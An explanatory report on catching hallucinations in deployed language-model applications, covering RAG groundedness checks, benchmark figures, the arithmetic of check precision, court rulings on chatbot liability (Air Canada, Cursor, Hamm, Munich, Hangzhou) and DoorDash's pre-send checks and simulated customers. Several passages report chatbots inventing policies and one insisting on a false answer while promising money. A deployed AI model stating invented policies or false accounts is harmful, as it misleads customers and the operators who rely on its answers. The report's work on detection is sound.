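# Detecting and monitoring hallucinations in deployed language model applications, by type of use and risk

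## What a hallucination is in a deployed application, and three ways to catch it

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and writes new text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Companies use these models to build applications such as customer service chatbots, search tools for internal documents, and assistants that draft medical notes or legal memos. These applications sometimes present as fact something that is untrue or unsupported by their sources, which is usually called hallucination.

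*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, defines hallucination as text that reads fluently but is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence." These are separate tests, because a statement can be supported by the documents an application received and still be false if those documents are wrong. Both matter in a deployed application, so a working definition of a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that is not supported by the evidence it should rest on. The definition is limited to statements presented as fact because invention is acceptable in a short story.

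Fluency makes hallucinations harder to detect. Alansari and Luqman point out that older, cruder language models often produced plain nonsense when they went wrong, which people spotted easily. A current model's wrong answers read just like its right ones, so a reader needs something other than tone to tell them apart.

### Answers built on documents

Many applications fetch relevant documents and have the model answer from them rather than from what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The operator first splits its documents into passages and builds a search index over them. When a question comes in, software searches the index, picks the handful of passages that look most relevant, and adds them to the model's input with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model then writes an answer, often with links to the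 passages. An answer is grounded if the passages support it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an application more recent information than the model's training data, and it gives people passages to check the answer against. It also adds sources of error, because the search can miss the right passage or return two that conflict. The model can still write something that no retrieved passage supports.

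For example, an online shop has a support chatbot that works this way. A customer asks about a refund on headphones bought three weeks ago. The search returns one passage of the shop's policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, except on sale items.

The chatbot might answer that the customer has 60 days, which contradicts the source. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. It is usually the easiest failure to catch because the evidence against it is already in the model's input.

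The chatbot might instead get the 30 days right but add that the shop pays for return postage, which the passage doesn't mention. This is an extrinsic hallucination. Alansari and Luqman note that such additions are often accurate, but nobody can tell from the passage whether this one is. If the shop doesn't pay, the customer has a promise that no employee made. Air Canada and the coding tool Cursor had roughly this problem when their support chatbots invented policies.

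Now suppose the shop cut its refund window to 14 days last month and nobody updated the passage. The chatbot answers "30 days," which is grounded in the passage but false. Even a perfect comparison with the passage won't catch the error. Some people would not call this a hallucination, since the model followed its instructions. The definition above counts it because the customer still gets a false statement. The repair is different because somebody has to correct the document, and a better model won't help.

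The last failure is an omission. In the example with the correct 30-day policy, the chatbot might reply that the refund window is 30 days, so a purchase from three weeks ago falls inside it. That is true, but the customer bought the headphones in a sale, and the answer leaves out the exclusion for sale items. An omission is not strictly a hallucination, because it contains no false statement. It belongs with the others because it misleads in the same way and because many checks miss it. These checks split an answer into claims, meaning statements that someone can verify one at a time, so they have nothing to verify when a sentence is missing. This gap matters a good deal in medical notes.

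### Why models still do it, and how often

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) groups the causes of hallucination by the stage at which they arise. Some come from the training data. Models learn correlations between words rather than established facts, so they make confident errors about subjects with thin or skewed coverage. Others come from training itself, which shapes how a model generalizes from what it has learned. The rest arise while the model is writing, from ambiguous context, the wording of the prompt and randomness in choosing the next word. These causes can compound. One of the paper's examples is GPT-3, a model from 2020, which produced fluent but fabricated prescriptions from incomplete clinical prompts. The literature search ends in 2025, so the paper is a better guide to how hallucinations arise than to how current models behave.

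Scoring also contributes to hallucination. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. Any guess that could be right therefore has a better expected score than a blank. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Developers who tune models toward the first kind of test are rewarding guesses over abstention, which means declining to answer when evidence or confidence is too weak.

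*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, asks questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering without giving the model documents to work from. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, leads at its highest setting, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12% of questions wrong. It declined or partially answered the remaining 9% or so.

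That is fast progress, since Artificial Analysis (2025) found in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the current test is, if anything, harder.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Fable 5.2 got 12% of the questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 57% because only about 21% of its responses were not correct. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%, because they nearly always decline or answer in part when they don't produce the right answer. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, though its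 name suggests that it is a tiny model, and it is unlikely that anyone would choose it for its knowledge.

An upgrade can also make a model more accurate but less likely to abstain when it should. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 in September, on the older version of the test. Fable 5.1 got more questions right, 67.2% against 65.4%, but it also answered more often when it should have abstained, with a hallucination rate of 72.6% against 63.6%. These rates imply that wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%, and the net score did not change.

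Vendors sometimes report "hallucination" figures that measure something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for that model, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark," against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably measure how often each model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, rather than its general error rate. The announcement describes a capability-hallucination evaluation of such claims and reports that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make them, which is almost exactly the ratio between the two percentages.

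A comparable figure for answers written from documents is harder to give. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard of how consistently models stick to the facts in their source material. It replaced its original test set with a larger and much harder one when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the leading models, so percentages from the old set can't be compared with those from the new one, and neither set of 2025 scores applies to Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. A deeper problem is that in most such tests, the program that decides which statements the source supports makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes FaithJudge to address the shortcomings of existing detectors. FaithJudge is an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. It uses a pool of hallucinations labeled by people,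 and its results on summaries, question answering and text written from data appear on a separate leaderboard. The labeled examples substantially improved the automatic ratings, which shows how much a published rate depends on the judge used.

An operator has to measure its own application's error rate, because none of these numbers provides it. The AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately difficult, and a refund chatbot mostly gets easy ones, but no benchmark contains the shop's out-of-date policy page.

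### Observability, evaluation and per-answer checks

Observability means recording enough of a running application's work to find out later what happened and why. The basic unit is the trace, a record of one request that includes the question, the retrieved documents, any calls to other software, the answer and the results of any checks. Say a customer complains about the 30-day answer. The answer alone doesn't show where the error came from, so an engineer opens the trace. If the model's input contains the old policy passage, the error came from the document. If the passage says "14 days," the model made the error. If there is no refund passage, the engineer checks the search.

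A pile of traces doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, though. Somebody has to complain, or go looking.

Evaluation is a systematic check for hallucinations. Before launch, the team runs the application on test questions with known answers. After launch, people or LLM judges grade a sample of real conversations. Test questions can expose the out-of-date policy if whoever writes the expected answer knows the current rule and doesn't copy it from the same outdated page. They can also expose omissions if the expected answer lists what a reply must contain.

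Evaluation can miss errors when customers ask questions that the test writers didn't anticipate. A sample can also be too small to measure the error rate precisely or catch rare errors. If graders find 4 wrong answers among 200, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only about a 2% chance of appearing in that sample. Evaluation also comes too late to help a customer who has already received a wrong answer.

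Per-answer checks automatically test individual answers. An answer must pass any blocking checks before the user sees it. Other checks run afterward and raise an alert if the answer fails. In a RAG application, the obvious test is to compare each claim with the retrieved passages, often using an LLM judge. Simpler rules, such as looking up whether a cited document exists, also work for some failures.

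Alansari and Luqman review five ways to build these checks, each with a weakness. Checks against retrieved evidence depend heavily on the quality of that evidence, as in the example of the stale refund policy. Checks that use the model's own uncertainty often fail when the model is confidently wrong. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers needs no outside evidence, but it struggles with subtle factual errors. Detectors trained on labeled examples can be accurate, but they need good labels. Comparing meanings using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) is less reliable on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little training data. They conclude that no single method does well in all circumstances and that combinations look more promising.

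The three approaches also support one another. Traces provide real conversations for evaluation, and a team can use evaluation to test how well its per-answer check works.

### Measuring a check

Three numbers describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of hallucinations that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination.

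Suppose an application gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them are wrong. A check catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The check catches 180 of the 200 wrong answers (90%), but it also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct ones (5%). Most flags are false alarms because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. Only 180 of the 670 flagged answers are wrong, so precision is about 27%. A reviewer reads nearly four flagged answers for every error found. At two minutes each, reviewing all 670 takes about 22 hours.

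If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same check, precision rises to 67% if 10% of answers are wrong and falls to about 8% if 0.5% are. So as a model improves, an unchanged check becomes less precise, because it finds fewer errors and raises about as many false alarms as before. To make half the flags correct at a 2% error rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%.

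Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The check in the table classifies 94.9% of the answers correctly, but a check that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly while catching no hallucinations.

The results in the same table look better from the customer's side. Of the 9,330 unflagged answers, 20 are wrong, or about 0.2%, down from 2%. Whether a tenfold cut in wrong answers is worth 490 false alarms depends on the application.

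### The risk profile

An application's risk profile consists of its likely types of failure, how much harm each would do, who would be harmed, and how likely someone is to notice in time. Answering five questions establishes most of this.

Some checks work by comparing an answer with evidence, such as the shop's policy document or the recording of the visit behind a medical note. None of these checks can be used when there is no evidence, which may be the case for a general question to a chatbot without documents.

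Whether someone catches a wrong answer depends partly on who reads it. An employee who knows the refund rules might notice a mistake, but a customer can't and has good reason to believe a reply from the shop. Lawyers and doctors can check what they read, but they may not do it at the end of a long day.

The time available for a check depends on how soon the user needs the answer. Someone in a support chat will wait a few seconds, so a blocking check has to be quick. A research assistant that works for twenty minutes can spend several more verifying its sources without users minding much.

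Errors differ in how much harm they do and who bears it. When an application wrongly promises a refund, the company loses roughly the price of the headphones and some goodwill. A wrong dose in a medical note is much more serious, and it harms the patient rather than the company that runs the software.

The risk depends partly on whether someone can undo the effects of a hallucination. A shop can honor a false promise made by its application, or apologize the next day. A court filing or a treatment decision is harder to take back, so an alert that arrives an hour later may be of little use.

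The answers can differ within one application. If the shop's chatbot gets the color of the headphones wrong, an overnight check of a sample of replies is probably enough. If it promises a refund, the shop has reason to check the reply before sending it and to hand doubtful cases to a person, which is called escalation. A 5% false alarm rate is easier to tolerate in this check because only replies about refunds go through it.

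## Air Canada and Cursor: support chatbots that invented policies

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that the airline did not offer. In 2025, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor attributed a problem caused by a software bug to a new policy that did not exist. Different checks would have caught these errors, although they look alike.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The facts of the airline's case come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people traveling because a close relative has died or is dying. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still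 get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to Air Canada's page on those fares, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the discounted fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying after the trip.

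Moffatt applied on November 17, well within the 90 days, and was still emailing the airline in February 2023. Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and within three days an Air Canada representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but not the refund.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website, and that its contract terms barred the claim. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected all three arguments. Air Canada never explained the first, but Rivers took it to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity," now the best-known line of the decision. Rivers called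 this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website." The second argument failed because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and the third because Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms.

Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

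It is unclear whether a language model wrote the reply, although people often cite the case as an early AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still picked from answers that employees had written in advance. If Air Canada's did too, a person probably wrote the mistake or forgot to update the answer, and other customers who asked the same question probably got the same false promise.

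Comparing the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to would have caught the error, whether the reply was prewritten or generated by a language model, because the two contradict each other on whether a customer can apply after traveling. The airline would have to check a prewritten answer only when the answer or the policy changed, but it would have to check every new reply from a language model.

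A rule requiring a source for every policy statement might well have allowed this reply, since it linked to an official page. The rule works only if the check also compares the statement with the linked page. An alert on similar complaints would have come late, because customers discover the error only when the airline refuses the refund. Traces would have helped more at that stage, because staff could have looked up the November conversation in February without needing a screenshot.

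### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025 Cursor, a product of the startup Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who asked customer support about this got an email from "Sam," a bot, saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The *New York Times* account excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* adds that the bot told several customers they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer.

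There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Many programmers work on more than one machine, and the explanation fit what users were seeing, which probably made it convincing. A user posted about the logouts and the reply on Hacker News and Reddit. The news spread quickly among developers, and some reported canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit that this was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot." He apologized and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

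Some of the anger was about the bot signing its replies as "Sam". Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that Cursor had failed to tell users Sam was a bot, Goldman reported. Truell later wrote on Hacker News that Cursor was now labeling AI replies to support emails.

Public accounts don't describe which documents Cursor's bot had to work from, so it is hard to say how it went wrong. Cursor could not have had a page announcing a policy that did not exist, and it may not have had a page ruling one out. If it didn't, a check that looks only for contradictions would have passed the reply, even though Air Canada's error did conflict with a page.

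The rule that policy statements need a source suits this case much better. Before the email goes out, software would detect that the draft tells customers what they may or may not do, look for a passage that supports it, find none and pass the ticket to a person. But the rule also stops true statements about policies that nobody has written down, so a company with patchy documentation will get many false alarms. The software also has to recognize policy statements, which is harder when the wording is as bland as "expected behavior."

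The bot should have declined to answer and escalated the ticket. The company was still investigating the bug, so better documents would not have supplied the right answer.

An alert on similar tickets could have revealed both the bug and the false explanation. Suppose Cursor normally got two tickets a day about logouts, arriving independently. Eight or more would then arrive in one day by chance only about once in two and a half years, so an alert set at eight would rarely be a false alarm. An engineer who opened those tickets would have seen replies to each complaint citing a policy the engineer had never heard of. The first seven customers would still have received the wrong answer, and one of them might have posted it online, so an alert can limit the damage from a false policy, but a blocking check is needed to prevent it.

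### What courts have decided since

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that other courts don't have to follow. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026 in a case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Its website chatbot had described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court ordered the company to stop making such claims. It rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), which compares the ruling with the Canadian one. The judgment was not yet final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

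On May 28, sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. In LG München I (2026), a publisher and its subsidiary complained about the overviews shown for searches that combined their online shop's name with the German word for a scam. The overviews linked the shop to subscription traps and included the accusation that it often changed its name. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies named in the overviews, and the source listed first did not mention the publishers.

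Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a person who makes a false statement is normally liable for it even if readers could disprove it with more research. They added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the links. They treated the text as Google's own statement because it was newly worded and contained conclusions that were not in the linked pages.

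For ordinary search results, German courts have accepted that a search engine can't verify every page it finds. LG München I held that an overview is different, because Google can at least compare it with the pages it is based on. A groundedness check makes the same comparison in a RAG application. The court did not need to decide whether a duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained in February by email and through Google's online form. Google replied to the email that it could not process complaints sent to that address. According to the publishers, a similar overview was still appearing eight days later.

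Google said its AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Xpert.Digital (2026) reported that Google intended to appeal the ruling.

A court in China was more lenient toward a chatbot's developer in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user named Liang false information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reported. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* summarizes the court's reasons. An AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. The chatbot is a service, so the developer is liable only if it was at fault, and the court found no fault because the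 developer had warned users about the system's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucinations. Liang had also shown no actual harm.

Cai also discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American case in which ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

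The courts differ most on whether good checks can be a defense. In British Columbia and Hangzhou, the courts asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, so an operator could offer records of its tests and checks as evidence. In Munich, the publishers did not have to prove fault to get an injunction, and Google's ability to check the text counted against it.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the facts rather than the law. Liang and the journalist were using general-purpose chatbots to ask about other organizations. Air Canada and Aesthetify deployed chatbots to answer questions about their own businesses, and a company is expected to know its own refund rules and doctors' qualifications. The Munich case doesn't fit this pattern, since Google was summarizing other people's pages. Even so, a company running a support chatbot would be unwise to rely on a disclaimer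 under the chat window that AI can make mistakes.

### What liability adds to the cost of an error

Honoring the chatbot's refund promise in November 2022 would have cost Air Canada C$650.88. The airline refused and ended up paying C$812.02, about 25% more, on top of staff time and bad publicity.

Liability also shifts the cost of false promises from customers to the operator, which gives the operator a financial reason to check the chatbot's answers. If customers had to absorb the losses, an operator might not bother. This incentive is limited, because few people will spend more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did. Cursor's cancellations came within days and didn't require a lawsuit.

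Publicity can also make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake. In June 2026, after CBC News called, a BMW dealership in Toronto honored its chatbot's mistaken offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's used car, The Drive reported. An employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount the customer owed as the amount the dealership would pay. Checking the offer against the dealership's policies might not have caught the error, but requiring a person to approve large offers could have.

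An injunction exposes a company to fines for future violations. Under the Munich order, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each one. A company can usually comply with an order about a web page by deleting a sentence, but a language model may produce the same claim again in different words. The operator therefore probably needs a check that blocks that specific claim, and has to keep running it after every model upgrade.

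### California's rule on reaching a person

California's new law on support chatbots regulates customers' access to a person and leaves the accuracy of answers to other laws. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the statute, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reported that the law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

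These businesses may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it.

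The law would not have done much for Cursor's customers, because Anysphere had about $100 million in annual revenue at the time, well below the threshold. The law would bar a larger company from presenting a bot as a human called Sam, but the 15-minute rule doesn't apply to requests made by email.

The law makes false alarms more expensive for the companies it does cover. If a check sends doubtful answers to the same employees who serve customers asking for a person, every sound answer it flags lengthens the queue. The check in the earlier example wrongly flagged 490 of 10,000 answers. A company that escalated all 490 would need enough staff to handle those conversations as well as the customers who had asked for help.

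## DoorDash: checking support answers before and after they are sent

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, has published detailed accounts of two systems for catching its support chatbots' mistakes. The 2024 system checked each reply before sending it and graded conversations afterward. By 2026, engineers were also testing chatbot changes on simulated customers before release.

### A two-stage check before sending

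*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAG chatbot that DoorDash built for Dashers, the independent contractors who deliver its orders. The chatbot searches DoorDash's existing help articles and answers from them. Without it, a Dasher in the middle of a delivery had to find the right article and then the right paragraph, and all the articles were in English.

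Dashers often described a problem over several messages, so the software first summarized the conversation. It used the summary to search for similar past cases, each linked to the help article that had resolved it. The model then drafted a reply with those articles in its input. An early mistake could ruin the reply. If the summary described a closed restaurant as a late order, the search would return the wrong article, and the draft could be useless even if it was grounded in that article.

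Some drafts contained outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash, often from the model's training data. Jia and colleagues first tried checking drafts with a more sophisticated model, but it was too slow and expensive. They replaced it with a two-stage check.

The first stage was a similarity test that took little compute. It compared the draft with successive segments of the article and passed it if any segment matched closely. Only drafts that failed went to an LLM judge, which also received the articles and the conversation so far. The judge checked whether the draft was grounded, fit the conversation and complied with company policy. If it rejected the draft, the system could have the model write another or transfer the Dasher to a human agent.

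Retrying adds delay and also raises the chance that a customer receives an invented answer. Suppose no article covers the question, so every draft contains an invention, and the check catches 90% of them. A single draft then has a 10% chance of passing the check. If the system allows three attempts and the check's misses are independent, the chance that one passes rises to 27%. Jia and colleagues favored human agents for the problem cases mainly because retries were slow and such cases were few, but the added risk is another good reason.

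### How a wrong number gets through

Suppose a help article tells Dashers to report a problem within 30 minutes, and the draft is identical except that it says "within 60 minutes." A similarity test of this kind usually compares the two texts' embeddings, which mostly reflect their topic. The topic is the same, so the draft passes. The judge would probably have detected the wrong number, but the draft never reaches it.

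Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings capture numbers. In one example, the question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two possible answers differ only in whether Alice has a 20% or a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time (guessing would score 50%). This task is harder than noticing that 30 and 60 differ, but the result suggests that similarity scores are unreliable for checking deadlines and amounts.

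The problem extends beyond numbers. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared detection methods on wrong ChatGPT answers that stayed close to their source in wording and topic. An embedding check set to catch 67% of the wrong answers also flagged about 78% of the correct ones, which is worse than flagging at random. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judged the answers, it also caught 67% of the wrong ones but flagged only 7% of the correct ones.

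In a two-stage check like DoorDash's, both stages have to flag a draft to block it, so their recalls multiply. With Sinha's figures, and assuming that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, the results would be:

| | Judge reads every draft | Similarity test, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations blocked | 67% | 45% |
| Sound answers blocked | 7% | 5.5% |
| Sound answers the judge has to read | 100% | 78% |

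The similarity test would cut the judge's work by about a fifth, but it would let through a third of the hallucinations without the judge checking them.

Jia and colleagues nevertheless reported that their check cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. If blocking alone produced the 90% reduction, the similarity test must have flagged at least 90% of hallucinations. In Sinha's experiment, a threshold strict enough to do that also flagged 99.5% of sound answers. So either DoorDash's first stage sent nearly every answer to the judge, which would have saved little money, or its chatbot's mistakes were easier to spot than ChatGPT's.

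The second explanation is plausible. Jia and colleagues describe hallucinations as replies unrelated, or only partly related, to the help articles. Similarity tests are good at finding completely off-topic replies. When Sinha made wrong answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the same kind of check caught 96% of them with no false alarms. But better models make fewer crude mistakes, so their remaining errors are more likely to be on topic, like the "60 minutes" answer.

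Software could help with that example by extracting every number in a draft and sending the draft to the judge if any of them is missing from the article. This fails when the wrong number also appears in the article, for instance if 60 minutes is the deadline for something else. It would be safer to send the judge every draft that mentions a deadline, a payment or a policy, however similar it looks to the article, and to keep the similarity test for the rest.

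### Grading conversations after sending

DoorDash also graded conversations after they ended. Jia and colleagues read thousands of transcripts and chose five aspects to monitor: whether the search found the right article, and whether the reply was accurate, used correct grammar and language, fit the conversation, and addressed the Dasher's request.

For each aspect, an LLM judge first answered open-ended questions about what had gone wrong. The team grouped the answers and turned the most common problems into fixed questions or text-matching rules. If the judge often reported replies in the wrong language, the team could add a question about whether the reply was in the Dasher's language. Open-ended answers can reveal unexpected problems but are hard to count, whereas fixed questions give a rate that the team can track from week to week.

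Human reviewers also read a random sample of transcripts, and the team compared their findings with the automatic grades. The sample has to be random because reviewers who read only the conversations that the judge flags would never see the problems it misses.

A judge's scoring categories can matter more than its ability to notice errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an ordering chatbot for a Singapore coffee brand. The chatbot's judge scored only whether it understood the customer's intent, used the brand's tone and personalized the reply. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and scored 113 of them under tone. The notes had no effect because the test that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores. That test flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations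 where people confirmed 23 defects.

DoorDash's method of building categories from observed problems makes this less likely, but its five aspects also had a gap. Jia and colleagues knew that the chatbot could take actions through other software and that its words had to match those actions, yet none of the five aspects specifically covers this. The gap became much more important once the chatbots were handling refunds.

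### Simulated customers

DoorDash's older support software followed decision trees, so an engineer who changed one branch could trace the effect. Changing a prompt is riskier because it can improve one kind of conversation and make another worse. For a long time, DoorDash tested changes on a small share of real users, often 1%, and had people read the transcripts (Gong and Bamba, 2026, *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*). This was slow and exposed those users to any new mistakes.

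*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. A language model extracts from a real support transcript what happened, what the customer wanted and how the customer behaved (for example, "frustrated, demanding, direct"). A second model then plays that customer in a new conversation. Before each message, it checks whether the chatbot has addressed the problem or is repeating itself, and it can ask for clarification, push back or demand a human agent.

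In live use, the chatbot calls tools, meaning other software that can retrieve an order or issue a refund. In a simulation, mock tools replace these and return responses that the engineers control. For example, an engineer can set the fraud check to report a suspicious account, then see whether the chatbot correctly refuses compensation. No money is actually refunded, and the engineer can repeat the test under the same conditions after every change. Some mocks start from real order data and alter only a few details, such as the delivery time.

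DoorDash used the simulator to fix one cause of hallucinations. Reviewers had noticed the chatbot misreading data fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist. Warne and colleagues suspected that these errors came from the raw tool logs, which filled much of the chatbot's input. They wrote a yes/no test for hallucinations, built scenarios from the failed conversations, and replaced the logs with a structured summary called the "case state."

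The first versions of the summary either left out details that the chatbot needed or were still cluttered. The team tried dozens of formats and prompts, running the simulations and the hallucination test after each change. Hallucinations in simulation eventually fell by 90%, and Warne and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to live conversations.

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, though. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The support agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The models were more polite, gave more information at once and rarely got angry. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

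This probably makes hallucination rates look too low as well. A customer who writes only "it never came" leaves a chatbot more to guess than one who gives the order number, the restaurant and the time. In one of Gong and Bamba's sample conversations, the simulated customer asks for an $18 refund and gets credits instead. When the customer objects, the chatbot admits the mistake but can't reverse it. The customer then thanks it for explaining and asks whether the credits work on takeout orders. Many real customers would have kept arguing or demanded to speak to a person.

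The model that plays the customer also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the same agent's success rate moved by up to 9 percentage points. They also found that simulations predicted results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a range of 15.2 points across seven simulators. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions, most often by volunteering information too early. Simulated customers can also hallucinate, as when one claimed to be turning off airplane mode on a phone but never did.

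DoorDash's simulator may do better, since it works from real transcripts and opening messages. Gong and Bamba compared 302 simulated conversations about order status with 175 live ones. The customer ended up with a human agent in 46% of the simulated conversations and 44% of the live ones. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to +11 percentage points. Similar escalation rates also don't imply similar hallucination rates.

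These problems matter less when engineers compare two versions of a chatbot using the same simulated customers. A simulator that makes both versions look too good can still show which is better, unless the change mainly affects the messy conversations the simulator leaves out.

### Comparing statements with tool responses

A help article can show whether a refund policy exists, but the evidence of whether a particular customer got a refund is in the trace. Before releasing a change, DoorDash checks, among other things, whether the chatbot claimed abilities it doesn't have or stated facts that the tool responses don't support.

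For example, a chatbot might tell a customer, "Your $55 refund has gone to your original payment method." The judge checks the trace for the call that issued the refund. The tool's response should show that the call succeeded, that the amount was $55 and that the money went to the original payment method rather than to DoorDash credits. If there was no such call, or if it returned an error, the statement is a hallucination. If the tool returns the amount and status in fixed fields, ordinary code can check them, and the judge only has to identify what the chatbot claimed. A statement that refunds take five to seven business days needs different evidence, such as the written policy.

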